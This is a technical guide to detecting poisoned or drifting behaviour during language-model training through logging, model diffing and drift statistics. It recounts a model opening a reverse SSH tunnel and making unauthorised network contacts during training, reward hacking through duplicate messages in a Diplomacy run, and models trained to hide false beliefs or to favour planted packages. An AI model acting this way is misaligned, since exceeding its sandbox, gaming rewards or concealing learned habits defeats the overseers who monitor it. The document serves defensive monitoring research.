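The best argument for runtime logs is an incident described in *Let It Flow* (2025), which occurred while a team was training ROME, a model for software tasks, on Alibaba Cloud servers. The cloud firewall reported attempts to reach internal machines and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The first signal came "not from training curves but from production-grade security telemetry." The team initially suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. It then matched the times of the alerts with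 its training records and traced the traffic to episodes in which the model had called tools and run code. In one case the model had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside that lets an outside machine reach back in. Neither the tunnel nor the suspicious traffic was part of the assigned tasks.

The account gives no counts, so we can't calculate a base rate from it. A firewall reports only traffic that breaks a rule, so it would have raised no alert if the model had fetched files increasingly often from an approved but unnecessary host. If each connection had been logged with the number of the rollout that made it, the team wouldn't have needed to match timestamps.

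For each rollout, the sandbox should record every address the program looked up, every connection it opened or tried to open, and every process it started. The log should include failed attempts because the model may be learning to try outside connections even in a sandbox without internet access, where they all fail. Contacts made by the sandbox itself, such as a download from the package mirror during setup, need a separate label.

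The parser can find calls that start other programs, such as Python's subprocess.run, and calls that execute text as code, such as eval and exec. A text search for "eval(" would also match PyTorch's model.eval(), which only switches a network to evaluation mode. The syntax tree distinguishes the two, but the parser can still miss a dangerous call if the code gives the function another name. A process log would show any program that the renamed call starts, but not text that eval runs inside Python itself.

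### Insecure idioms

Some short patterns make code less secure without breaking it. For example, a program may disable server certificate checks, paste user input into a database query, or store a password in the source code. Static checkers already have rules for many of these patterns, so extracting them takes little work, but the rules can also flag harmless code. MD5, an old hash function, is unsafe for storing passwords but acceptable for spotting accidentally duplicated files, and a checker that matches only the function's name flags both uses.

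A constant rate of false alarms matters less for monitoring drift than for a programmer who has to fix each one. If 30% of a rule's hits are false alarms at every checkpoint, a rise in hits still means the code has changed. But the error rate may change too, since new tasks can bring more harmless uses of MD5, so someone should read a sample of the hits whenever a rule's count changes.

The log should count violations of each rule separately, because the total can stay level while disabled certificate checks replace hard-coded passwords. It should also count the programs where each violation could occur. For disabled certificate checks, these are the programs that make an encrypted connection. If 2% of all programs disable the check but only 10% make an encrypted connection, the rate among programs that make one is 20%.

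The background rate is high for this family as well. Wang and colleagues cite earlier estimates that between 12% and 65% of generated code samples contain a security weakness, depending on the model and the task. A monitor therefore can't treat one insecure program as evidence of poisoning and has to look for change in a particular pattern.

### Recommended products, sources and domains

A model can favour a supplier in the services its code calls, the products it names and the sources it links to. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a benchmark that measures the first of these. It has 20 Python scenarios, such as file storage or translation, in which several cloud providers offer comparable services. Ten of the tested models had ties to one of those providers and three had none. Catal and colleagues measured how much more often a model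 chose its own provider's services than the three unaffiliated models did.

When the models wrote single pieces of code, six of the ten showed a statistically significant preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest, at 18.8 percentage points towards Google's services, and this grew to 39.2 points when it built a repository of ten files with an agent's tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned slightly away from Google in single pieces of code but 16.3 points towards it in repositories. A probe set made only of short prompts would have missed Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for Google, so a monitor needs samples of both single pieces of code and repositories.

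Catal and colleagues measured finished models and made no claim about intent or cause. Popularity, documentation and training data could all contribute to their results, and comparison with unaffiliated models only partly corrects for these factors. A team monitoring its own training can compare the model more closely with its own earlier checkpoints.

A model's choices in different files of the same repository aren't independent. When Gemini 2.5 Flash picked a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of the choices in later files, even though the tasks in those files did not depend on the first choice. The rollout is a safer unit to count than the file, since counting ten such files as ten separate decisions would greatly overstate the evidence.

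Catal and colleagues assigned code to a provider by searching for the provider's libraries, web addresses and service names. An output that used two providers counted as half for each. Two of the researchers labelled 400 samples by hand, and after corrections the automatic labels matched the agreed ones in 397. But they based the corrections on those same samples, so accuracy on new code is probably lower.

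A model's recommendations in prose need to be logged separately, because they are a poor guide to what it does. Twist, Harman and colleagues asked eight models to rank programming languages for five kinds of project, then compared the rankings with the code the models wrote. The top recommendation matched the most-used language in 7 of 40 cases. A monitor that tracked only the code or only the recommendations would miss an attacker who shifted only the other.

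Links are easy to extract and can usually be logged as domains. However, sites such as GitHub host millions of unrelated projects, so the log must also include the project's name, and link shorteners hide the destination. Product names are harder to extract because some are also ordinary words, such as the Python library Requests, and because a mention isn't always a recommendation, as in "avoid csvlark". A small language model can label such cases, as long as the team uses the same model throughout the run.

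### Language, length, format, comments and names

These features take almost no compute to extract. Character codes identify the script, and the label on a code block usually gives the programming language. Human languages are hard to identify reliably in very short answers. Pattern matching finds headings, lists and boxed answers. Length needs separate counts for reasoning, prose and code. Outputs that hit the length limit need a flag because their natural length is unknown.

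Their weakness is that clean training changes them so much, as when the model trained by Raj and colleagues switched to English. They are still worth logging, partly because they help explain changes in other features. For example, a model that starts to write longer programs will import more packages, even if it still chooses between packages in the same way.

Programming language deserves more attention than the other features because it determines which packages and kinds of error are possible. Twist, Harman and colleagues tested models on five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was still the most-used language in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust at all. A sudden increase in Rust use would therefore be easy to detect.

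Comments and variable names are, for the most part, the least important features to log. But a monitor should search comments for package names, install commands and links, because people copy these and a coding agent that later reads the file may act on them. Python's syntax tree drops comments, so the monitor has to get them from the tokenizer, which runs before the parser. Variable names are usually a matter of style, but an odd name that recurred across unrelated tasks would be worth checking, since an attacker could search public code for it to find programs that the model had written.

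### Two records for a long tail

Packages, hosts, domains and invented names all have a few common values and many rare ones, which complicates the statistics. For the common values, a table of shares at each checkpoint is enough. If NumPy's share of solutions rises from 40% to 55%, a thousand rollouts are enough to show the change clearly with any standard test.

The table fails for rare values. At a share of 0.1%, csvlark will appear on average once in a sample of a thousand rollouts, and there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in the sample at all. If the team groups all rare packages under "other", csvlark can rise from 0.1% to 1% by displacing other rare packages while the group's total stays at 20%. If the team gives each of several thousand packages its own row, most rows will hold a zero or a one, and at every checkpoint some will double by chance.

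A second record deals with this by storing first appearances. When the model produces a value for the first time, the monitor saves the step, environment, task and reward, and notes whether the prompt or the task's files contained the name. It then counts the distinct prompts on which the value recurs. That count matters more than the first appearance, because a strange import is usually an accident if it appears once but usually not if it recurs on 30 unrelated prompts.

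The log should also record when each feature first appears in each environment. Csvlark, at 0.1% overall, may well have first appeared early in the run, along with hundreds of other rare features. Its first appearance in web-server tasks, around step 500 in the earlier example, is more informative because it suggests that the habit has spread beyond the tasks where it was learned.

An alarm for every new value would go off too often to be useful. In the pull requests that Twist and Zhang studied, agents added 2,128 dependencies, which included 1,119 distinct packages, so most new names will be ordinary variety. By a formula from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next value is new is roughly the number of values seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 10,000 imports include 300 packages that appeared once, about 3% of the next imports should be new. A rate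 well above that on comparable prompts means that something has changed, perhaps only the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Twist, Harman and colleagues found that models with higher default temperatures used more varied libraries, so the log should include the temperature too.

### One entry in the log

Here is what a monitor might store for the csvlark solution in the running example. All values are invented.

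```
step                 340
environment          data-files (batch added at step 320)
task, rollout        orders-by-customer, 6 of 8
reward               1 (group mean 0.75; group used in update)
temperature          1.0
extractor            version 12; file parsed
imports written      csvlark
modules loaded       csvlark 1.4.2; csv (loaded by csvlark)
package source       preinstalled in the environment's sandbox
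registry             on PyPI; first release 5 months ago
named in task files  no
first seen           run: step 12; environment: step 322
prompts with value   41 in this environment; 3 elsewhere
hosts contacted      none
processes started    none
dynamic execution    none
security rules hit   none
links, products      none
output               Python, English, 31 lines, 4 comments
```

Nothing in this entry is alarming on its own, but a reader comparing it with the others might notice that a new package came preinstalled with a recently added environment and has already appeared on 41 of that environment's prompts. The entry also records that the group was used in the update, which Raj and colleagues did not log.

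### What to log first

None of the studies above tested whether logging any of these features would have exposed a poisoned training run. The order below is therefore a judgement about how useful each feature is relative to the resources needed to log it, for a model that mainly writes code.

| Rank | Family | Harm if unnoticed | Worth to an attacker | Extraction | Steadiness in clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
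| 1 | Packages, versions and invented names | High | High | Cheap; exact once names are resolved | Unmeasured |
| 2 | Hosts, processes and dynamic execution | High | High | Mostly exact, but needs changes to the sandbox | Unmeasured |
| 3 | Insecure idioms | High | High | Cheap; many false alarms | Unmeasured |
| 4 | Products, sources and domains | Moderate | High | Approximate; needs checks by hand | Unmeasured |
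| 5 | Language, length and format | Moderate | Low | Very cheap | Poor |
| 6 | Comments and variable names | Low | Low | Very cheap | Unmeasured |

Packages come first because the parser already exists and the attack is easy to imagine. A team whose agents can reach the internet should swap the top two rows, because a missing network log can't be rebuilt and the ROME incident shows that harm can occur during training. For an assistant that mostly answers questions, products and sources should be at the top, even if they can't be extracted perfectly. The steadiness column is the weakest part of the table. A team can start filling it in with little effort by running the same extraction on saved rollouts from earlier runs that it has reason to trust.

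## How can a team find shifts in features it did not think to log?

A team can find shifts it did not think to log through model diffing, which automatically searches for systematic differences between two models, such as two checkpoints from the same training run. A log only shows changes in features that someone chose to count. For example, OpenAI's models developed a habit of using goblin metaphors, which a team would have had no reason to log in advance. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists studies that have applied model diffing to fine-tuned models, distilled models and successive stages of pretraining.

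A team can look for shifts in unlogged features by having a language model describe how the outputs of two checkpoints differ, by tagging the outputs with interpretable features, or by comparing the probabilities that the two checkpoints give to each token. These methods produce hypotheses, such as "the later checkpoint uses more tables", which may be wrong.

### Asking a language model what changed

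In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two models on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They collected one answer per prompt from each model, showed each pair to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to list the differences. They then replaced both models' names with one placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" could fall into the same cluster. An embedding model converted each difference into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions close together, and a clustering algorithm grouped them.

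Gemini then summarised each cluster as a single hypothesis. The researchers attributed each hypothesis to the model that accounted for most of the differences in its cluster, and dropped the cluster if that model's share was below 65%.

The next step was to check the hypotheses on 500 prompts that had played no part in the search. A judge model saw a hypothesis and a pair of answers in random order, and chose the answer that fitted it better, or neither. The judge didn't know which model the hypothesis was about. If it makes $c$ correct choices and $w$ wrong ones over $n$ pairs, then

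$$\text{frequency} = \frac{c+w}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+w}.$$

Earlier work used a score equivalent to $(c-w)/n$, which combines frequency and accuracy into one number. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. A planted habit would probably look like the first. For example, if csvlark appears in 10% of one checkpoint's solutions and 0.1% of the other's, its frequency is about 10% and its accuracy about 99%.

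The search is less certain to propose csvlark in the first place. If only 50 of the 1,000 prompts involve reading a CSV file, about five pairs will differ in their use of csvlark. Gemini might describe some of those as "uses a third-party library", and five descriptions may be too few to form a cluster. A search restricted to data-file tasks would have about 100 such pairs.

### Tagging text with a sparse autoencoder

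A language model internally represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts that list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, and it is trained to rebuild the original list from the few nonzero entries. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, and people can recognise what some features respond to, such as royal titles or the syntax of a table.

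A team can use a different model from the one in training to read the text. Kempf and colleagues passed all the answers through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which features became active anywhere in each answer. They compared the share of each model's answers in which each feature was active, and kept the features with the largest differences. Gemini labelled these from examples and turned them into hypotheses. They gave Llama the prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about hurting a friend than after one about helping them.

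Because the same reader tags every checkpoint, the shares are comparable across the whole run. A team can also tag old rollouts from checkpoints it has deleted. But the method only detects what the SAE has a feature for. The name csvlark probably wasn't in the reader's training data, so the import may activate only general features for imports and CSV files, which would also activate on Python's built-in csv module. In that case, the shares would hardly change as csvlark spread.

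### A change in formatting and a missed assumption

Kempf and colleagues compared a stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both methods found that the preview formatted its answers more heavily, which nobody had documented. A simple pattern search confirmed this. The share of answers with a Markdown table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with LaTeX equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The language model's hypothesis was that the preview used tables to organise information, while the SAE's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. The SAE's hypothesis is less informative but easier to turn into a counter.

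Another test used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, and one hypothesis about it had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of only 3.4%. Only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. The SAE method missed this sevenfold drop, which a word count would have shown, so a search can't replace the fixed log.

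Hypotheses were less accurate when the models were more alike. Their average accuracy was more than 87% for the fine-tuned models, but for the two Gemini releases it was 63.4% with the language model and 72.3% with the SAE. Two checkpoints 20 steps apart will usually be more alike than two releases, so a team may have to compare checkpoints that are further apart and accept a later warning.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. The hypotheses described real side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers, but none mentioned gender. The model did reveal the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, so Kempf and colleagues checked whether any of their WildChat prompts could have revealed it.

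They found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. They sampled 200 answers to each of these from both the original and the fine-tuned model. The answers assumed a female user less than 7% of the time for either model, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judges were also unreliable. One treated almost identical advice containing the words "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer but not in another.

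The assumption therefore hardly appeared in the text the methods searched. A team monitoring its own training run has an advantage because it has the rollouts from the tasks where the model might be learning the habit. It should search those rollouts separately for each environment, and also search responses to a general set of prompts. This still won't reveal a behaviour whose trigger appears in neither the rollouts nor the general prompts.

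### Searching a reinforcement learning run

The Gemini and Gemma tests compared finished models. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, searched for changes during reinforcement learning. They used a form of GRPO to train Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model, to play Full-Press Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. Two runs of 25 steps produced 6,400 rollouts. The model improved in only one run, and most of the analysis used 900 rollouts from that run.

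Yan and colleagues processed the rollouts with Gemma 3 27B and an SAE of about 262,000 features. They ranked the features by how closely their activity rose or fell with the training step. A language model described the top-ranked features, rated how interesting they were, and then grouped similar ones into "Meta-Features". For comparison, they had a language model summarise each rollout, then summarise the summaries for each step, and then propose trends.

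Each hypothesis was tested with a judge model. The judge saw one 250-token passage from the first five steps and one from the last five, and said which came later, once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis passed if it improved the judge's accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

| Source of the hypothesis | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped SAE features | 26 of 29 | 90% |
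| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Summaries by a language model | 3 of 14 | 21% |

Grouping clearly helped, but the comparison with summaries is less fair. A 250-token passage can show that the model calls itself an emperor, but it can seldom show that the model pursued an alliance for a whole game. The researchers also centred one of the two passages on a clear example of the behaviour, which makes the question easier. When they chose both passages at random, the average improvement was about the same (7 to 8 percentage points). It is also unclear which single features and summaries passed, because every example the paper lists for those two groups has a p-value above 0.05.

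People's ratings were a poor guide to which hypotheses were useful. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where they came from. On average, they found 90% of the summaries helpful, compared with 85% of the grouped features and 63% of the single ones, even though the summaries had the worst test results.

In a second study, 32 volunteers judged which of two passages came later, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Only 8 of the 18 hypotheses improved their accuracy. The best hypothesis, that the model increasingly proposed dividing the map into spheres of influence, raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. The worst hypothesis, that the model struggled less with its tools, lowered it by 48. Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses improved accuracy, but only one of the six from summaries did. The study collected 277 responses, so the figure for any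 single hypothesis is rough.

One reason for the failures is that a true trend may not appear in a particular passage. The model started to write in foreign languages more often, but several of the pairs contained no foreign language, and volunteers who had been told about the trend did worse. Reviewers should therefore test a hypothesis about a whole run by counting over many rollouts, and shouldn't use it to judge a single one.

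The search also uncovered reward hacking. The reward included 0.02 for each message sent during certain phases of the game, and one SAE feature showed the model sending duplicate messages. While investigating this by hand, the researchers noticed that the model had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. A pattern search of the text confirmed both behaviors. The diary duplication seems to have spread from the rewarded message duplication, and it's hard to imagine anyone listing it in advance as a feature to log.

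The SAE features also separated the two runs before the reward did. From step 6, a simple classifier using 20 features could tell their rollouts apart fairly well, although the runs earned similar rewards until step 9. Most of the signal came from one feature, which tracked whether the model correctly used the tool that ends a phase. Only the successful run learned to do this. Counting successful calls to that tool would probably have given the same warning with less work, if anyone had known to log them.

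Yan and colleagues discarded features that their language model rated below 3 out of 5 for interest, which would be risky in a security monitor. They instructed the model to rate generic language patterns 2 and formatting 1, and a preference for one library might well get a low rating too. Ranking features by how much they changed, and keeping the dull ones, would be safer for finding planted habits.

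### Comparing token probabilities

A text search can miss a rare behaviour because few or no sampled outputs contain it. Token probabilities avoid that problem, because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including those it hardly ever produces. Neither checkpoint has to generate any text for this comparison. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) gave pairs of models the same existing text, about 80 million words, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each word. They then used an SAE to find groups of words in similar contexts that one model predicted better. This revealed differences in formatting and syntax even between models with nearly the same average score on the text.

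Kempf and colleagues also tried a probability method, which looked for points in an answer where each model confidently predicted a different next token. They let each model continue from those points and found mostly small formatting differences, such as single or double dollar signs around an equation.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success by adding up small changes across many contexts. They worked with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the change is

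$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{later}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{earlier}}(x).$$

By default, the method uses the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, usually random web pages. At each of these 30,000 positions, it picks the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then reports the 100 tokens picked most often overall. A team can swap the two models to find the tokens whose logits fell most. The method needs logits for the whole vocabulary and a tokenizer that both models share, but not the models' weights or activations.

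The most impressive test used a Llama 70B model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Diff Mining surfaced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, even though the web text was unrelated to them. For example, at 14.9% of positions, "Kotlin" was among the most boosted tokens, and one of the beliefs was about Kotlin code.

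However, a token reveals the topic of a belief, not its content. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" can't tell from it that the model thinks reward models dislike nullable types. Kocher and colleagues also had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that list would have to guess which of "iron", "math", "XYZ" and "for" mattered. Kocher and colleagues did show that an AI agent investigating a different model, trained on false facts about baking, did better when it had the token list.

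The results depend on the text used. Colour words appeared with multilingual text and suggested a belief about answers in Spanish, and "odds" appeared with school maths problems and suggested a belief about probabilities. Random web pages contain few import statements, so a team worried about packages should use unfinished programs, including some that stop just after the word "import".

Suppose csvlark's probability at such a point rises from 0.1% to 1%. In 1,000 programs sampled from each checkpoint, it would appear about once at the first and ten times at the second. Its log-odds rise by 2.3, which the team can measure at a single position without sampling. But much rarer tokens can rise further. A token that goes from one in a billion to one in ten million gains 4.6, and would rank above csvlark even though the model will almost never produce it. A team could reduce this noise by ignoring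 tokens whose probability stays below, say, one in 10,000. The tokenizer will probably also split csvlark into pieces, so the list might contain only a fragment of the name.

Kocher and colleagues mostly tested models fine-tuned on written examples. Diff Mining still worked when they mixed in twice as much unrelated text, which is encouraging for training runs with many environments. However, they don't report testing it on a model trained against verifiers.

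### Comparing activations across checkpoints

A team that has the weights of its checkpoints can also look for changes inside them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fixed-SAE Track, which trains one SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and every checkpoint. The team then runs each checkpoint's activations through this SAE and compares the average activity of each feature. The checkpoints need to share an SAE because separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in the next.

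Du and colleagues applied this method to 13 checkpoints of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, saved every 50 steps while GRPO trained it on maths. Most of the change was in about ten of the 12,288 features, and it was greatest in the model's late layers. The features that grew responded to arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters and paragraph breaks, while those that shrank responded to things like the objects and units in a problem. Some of this formatting was rewarded, because an answer counted only if it appeared in a tag or a box.

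They then tested whether the features caused the change in behaviour. Adding the directions of the growing features to the starting model's activations raised the share of answers in a tag or box from 9.2% to 60.0%, compared with 53.3% for the trained model. Adding random directions did not have a similar effect. Text searches can't provide this kind of causal evidence.

About 86% of the growth took place in the first 50 steps, before the team saved its second checkpoint. Du and colleagues describe the drift as gradual, but most of it would look like a single jump to anyone who compared only the saved checkpoints, so early checkpoints should be closer together.

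The shared SAE also left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a change in that half would go unnoticed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* names the faithfulness of such decompositions as a concern for all methods of this kind. The SAE learns from all the checkpoints together, so if a team trains it early in a run, it may have no feature for a habit that emerges later.

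One of their other runs shows why a team should look at training rollouts as well as test prompts. On its training problems, the model's answers shrank from 205 tokens to 9, because it had learned to earn the reward with a bare answer. On held-out maths problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length, so a search on those alone would have missed the change. In contrast, a general set of prompts was too broad to reveal the gender assumption.

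### Turning a discovery into a counter

The methods differ in the access they need and in what they are likely to find. The entries on what each method tends to miss are partly inferred from how the method works.

| Method | What it needs | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model compares outputs | Text from both checkpoints | Broad changes, such as tone, length or harmful advice | Rare details, such as one package name |
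| SAE in a reader model | Text, and a reader with an SAE | Specific wording, syntax and habits that grow over a run | Overall length; names the reader doesn't know |
| Diff Mining | Full logits and a shared tokenizer | Topics and words that have become more likely, even if still rare | Meaning and context; behaviour spread over many tokens |
| Fixed-SAE Track | Activations from every checkpoint | Internal changes, which the team can then test for cause | Anything the SAE fails to reconstruct |

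For a training team with full access, running Diff Mining on code looks like the best first search for a favoured package. For changes in advice or tone, the best first search looks like a comparison by a language model. Nobody has tested either method on a poisoned run.

The team should add whatever a search finds to the log as a fixed feature, partly because results from successive searches are hard to compare. Each search may produce different clusters with different wording, so a trend that disappears from one report to the next may still be continuing. A fixed counter applies the same rule at every checkpoint.

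A search will also produce some false discoveries. If none of 262,000 SAE features had changed, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 13,000 of them. The largest measured changes also tend to be overestimates, because chance helped put them at the top. The team should therefore first run the counter on rollouts that were not used in the search.

Suppose a search suggests that later solutions more often save an extra copy of the input file. The team writes a rule that finds calls that make this copy in the syntax tree, checks the rule by hand on 100 programs, and runs it on all its stored rollouts. It can then see when the copying began and in which environment. For a feature that no simple rule can capture, such as an assumption about the user's gender, a language model has to label the outputs, as it does for product names, and the team should regularly compare a sample of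 its labels with a person's.

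## How is drift measured across checkpoints and for each environment?

Once a team has a counter for a feature, it can measure drift by testing whether two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain. The outputs can come from a fixed probe set or from training itself.

### Fixed prompts and training rollouts

A probe set is a fixed list of prompts that the team gives to every checkpoint. Since the prompts stay the same, a change in the outputs must come from the model, the sampling settings, the software that runs the model, or chance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, includes a probe of this kind that measures the KL divergence from the starting model on neutral prompts every 25 to 50 steps.

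Fixed prompts also make small shifts easier to detect, because the team can compare the two models prompt by prompt. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) does this for a vision model that draws a box around an object and names its category. Training rewarded only the position of the box, so the category was unrewarded. Over 10,000 test samples, the share with a correct box and a wrong category rose from 4.01% to 4.98%. In 229 samples the error appeared only after training, and in 132 it appeared only before. If training had made no difference, each of these 361 samples would have been equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 3.7 in 10 million. A test that ignored the pairing would give a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

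A probe set reveals only the habits that its prompts bring out. If it contains no data-file tasks, the model could start importing csvlark in all such tasks without any change in the probe outputs. A probe for rare features should also sample at the training temperature. The recipe in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a project that trains software agents, samples rollouts at temperature 0.7 but evaluates with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. A package that the model would import in 10% of sampled solutions may never appear under greedy decoding.

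Training rollouts require no extra sampling, come from the tasks the model is learning, and cover the whole run. In one *OpenThoughts-Agent* run, the average reward peaked near 0.51 and then collapsed to about 0.13, as about 80% of rollouts timed out. The team took its final model from before the collapse, so testing only that model would not have revealed it.

But the prompts differ from step to step, so a change in the rollouts may only reflect a change in the tasks. Rollouts also can't show whether a habit has spread to tasks outside training. Some rollouts come from an older model than their step number suggests. To keep its hardware busy, the same recipe lets rollouts lag up to 16 steps behind the model being updated, in a run of only 48 steps. The log should therefore record which version of the weights produced each rollout.

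*OpenThoughts-Agent* also compares the model's behavior on held-out tasks before and after training. The model made 31% more tool calls per task after training on one data source and 8% fewer after training on another. The starting model and recipe were the same, which suggests the environment can determine the direction of drift. However, the starting model used 0.63 self-correcting phrases per task in one comparison and 19.7 in the other, so the held-out tasks evidently differed as well. Running both trained models on the same probe set would have removed that ambiguity.

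### Choosing the reference

The starting model is the natural reference for measuring total drift. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one is better for locating a sudden jump, but can miss a slow rise if it is the only comparison. Suppose csvlark appears in 0.2% of solutions at the start and gains 0.05 in log-odds per step, and the team samples 1,000 solutions every ten steps. The expected counts in the first five samples are 2, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Chance could easily produce the difference between any two neighbouring counts, but it would produce a gap as wide as 2 against 15 only about once in 400 comparisons.

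Late in training, almost every feature will differ from the starting model, so a clean sibling run, which trains the same starting model on trusted tasks, gives a better idea of how much drift to expect. This requires a second training run, and a sibling trained on the same purchased tasks would be poisoned in the same way.

Two clean runs will also differ from each other. *OpenThoughts-Agent* reports three runs that differed only in small details, such as the learning rate or when the model was saved. Their average scores spanned 1.6 points on the main benchmarks and 2.0 on the others. The team also evaluated one checkpoint twice, and its scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 on one with only 50 tasks. Much of the apparent difference between runs was therefore evaluation noise. For package shares, a monitoring team could likewise separate sampling noise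 from variation between runs by sampling one checkpoint twice before comparing it with another run.

Using the wrong reference checkpoint can distort a drift measurement more than noise does. In an early comparison, Raj and colleagues measured the effect of reinforcement learning against the supervised checkpoint from the end of the previous pass through the data, instead of the one from which reinforcement learning had started.

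| Benchmark | Change from the wrong checkpoint | Change from the right one |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | +40.00 | +1.46 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.78 | +9.47 |
| CrossSum-Indic (summarisation) | −10.87 | +5.81 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | +2.26 | −0.12 |

Almost the entire AIME gain came from earlier supervised training, and three of the four changes had the wrong sign. Nearly all the baseline scores agreed across result files, so comparing them had not exposed the mistake. The researchers found it from the model path recorded with the evaluation. A monitor should also store a hash of the reference weights, a short code computed from the file's contents, because a recorded path doesn't show whether the file was later moved or overwritten.

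### Measuring the difference

Suppose a team sorts solutions to data-file tasks by the library that reads the file. The shares below are invented.

| Library | Reference | Later checkpoint | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| csv | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |
| pandas | 45.0% | 44.0% | −1.0 |
| csvlark | 0.1% | 10.0% | +9.9 |
| Others | 6.9% | 4.0% | −2.9 |

For a single feature, the difference in rates is the simplest measure. Csvlark's is 9.9 percentage points. To summarise the whole table, write $p_k$ for the reference share of library $k$ and $q_k$ for its later share. The total variation distance is

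$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k| = \frac{0.060+0.010+0.099+0.029}{2} = 0.099.$$

This is the smallest share of solutions that would have to switch library to turn the reference column into the later one.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) gives more weight to a library that was rare before. It compares each column with their average, $m_k = (p_k+q_k)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}.$$

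For csvlark, $m_k$ is 0.0505, so the two logarithms are −5.66 and 0.986. Its contribution is half of (0.001 × −5.66 + 0.100 × 0.986), or 0.046. The other three rows add 0.004, and the total is 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 9.9% of solutions had instead switched from csv to pandas, total variation would still be 0.099, but the JSD would be 0.008. The JSD is therefore better for detecting when a rare package becomes common. It also stays finite when a package appears for the first time, whereas the KL divergence of the later column from the reference would be infinite.

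Both distances are above zero even when the model hasn't changed, because two random samples differ by chance. With the reference shares above, the total variation between two samples of 1,000 solutions from the same model averages about 0.02. With 500 equally common packages instead of four rows, it averages about 0.39. The team therefore can't interpret a raw distance over many rare packages until it knows how large that distance usually is when nothing has changed.

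A permutation test estimates how far apart two sets of outputs would be by chance. The team pools the two sets, splits them again at random many times, and calculates the distance for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the observed one. If rollouts for the same prompt may resemble one another, the team should keep them together when shuffling.

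For a numerical feature such as length, sorting the values into bins would lose information. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic avoids this. It uses $F(x)$, the share of outputs no longer than $x$, and takes the largest gap between the two models:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{later}}(x)|.$$

If 60% of the reference solutions have at most 30 lines, compared with 45% of the later ones, the gap at that length is 0.15. If no other length gives a wider gap, $D$ is 0.15. With 1,000 solutions in each set, a gap above 0.06 is significant at the 5% level. But $D$ is insensitive to large changes in a few solutions. If 1% of solutions became ten times as long and the rest stayed the same, $D$ could not exceed 0.01.

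Whole texts need yet another measure. A team can embed each output and compare the two sets of vectors by their energy distance. With $X$ and $X'$ drawn from the reference and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the later checkpoint, it is

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert .$$

The distance is positive when outputs from different models lie further apart than outputs from the same model. It covers every property that the embedding represents, but it detects rare changes poorly. In the simplest case, where the embedding places solutions with csvlark at one point and all others at a second point one unit away, the formula reduces to $2(q-p)^2$. A rise in csvlark use from 0.1% to 10% then gives a distance of 0.02, while a rise from 0.1% to 1% gives 0.00016. A real embedding would probably place csvlark solutions very close to those that use csv, which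 would shrink the distance further.

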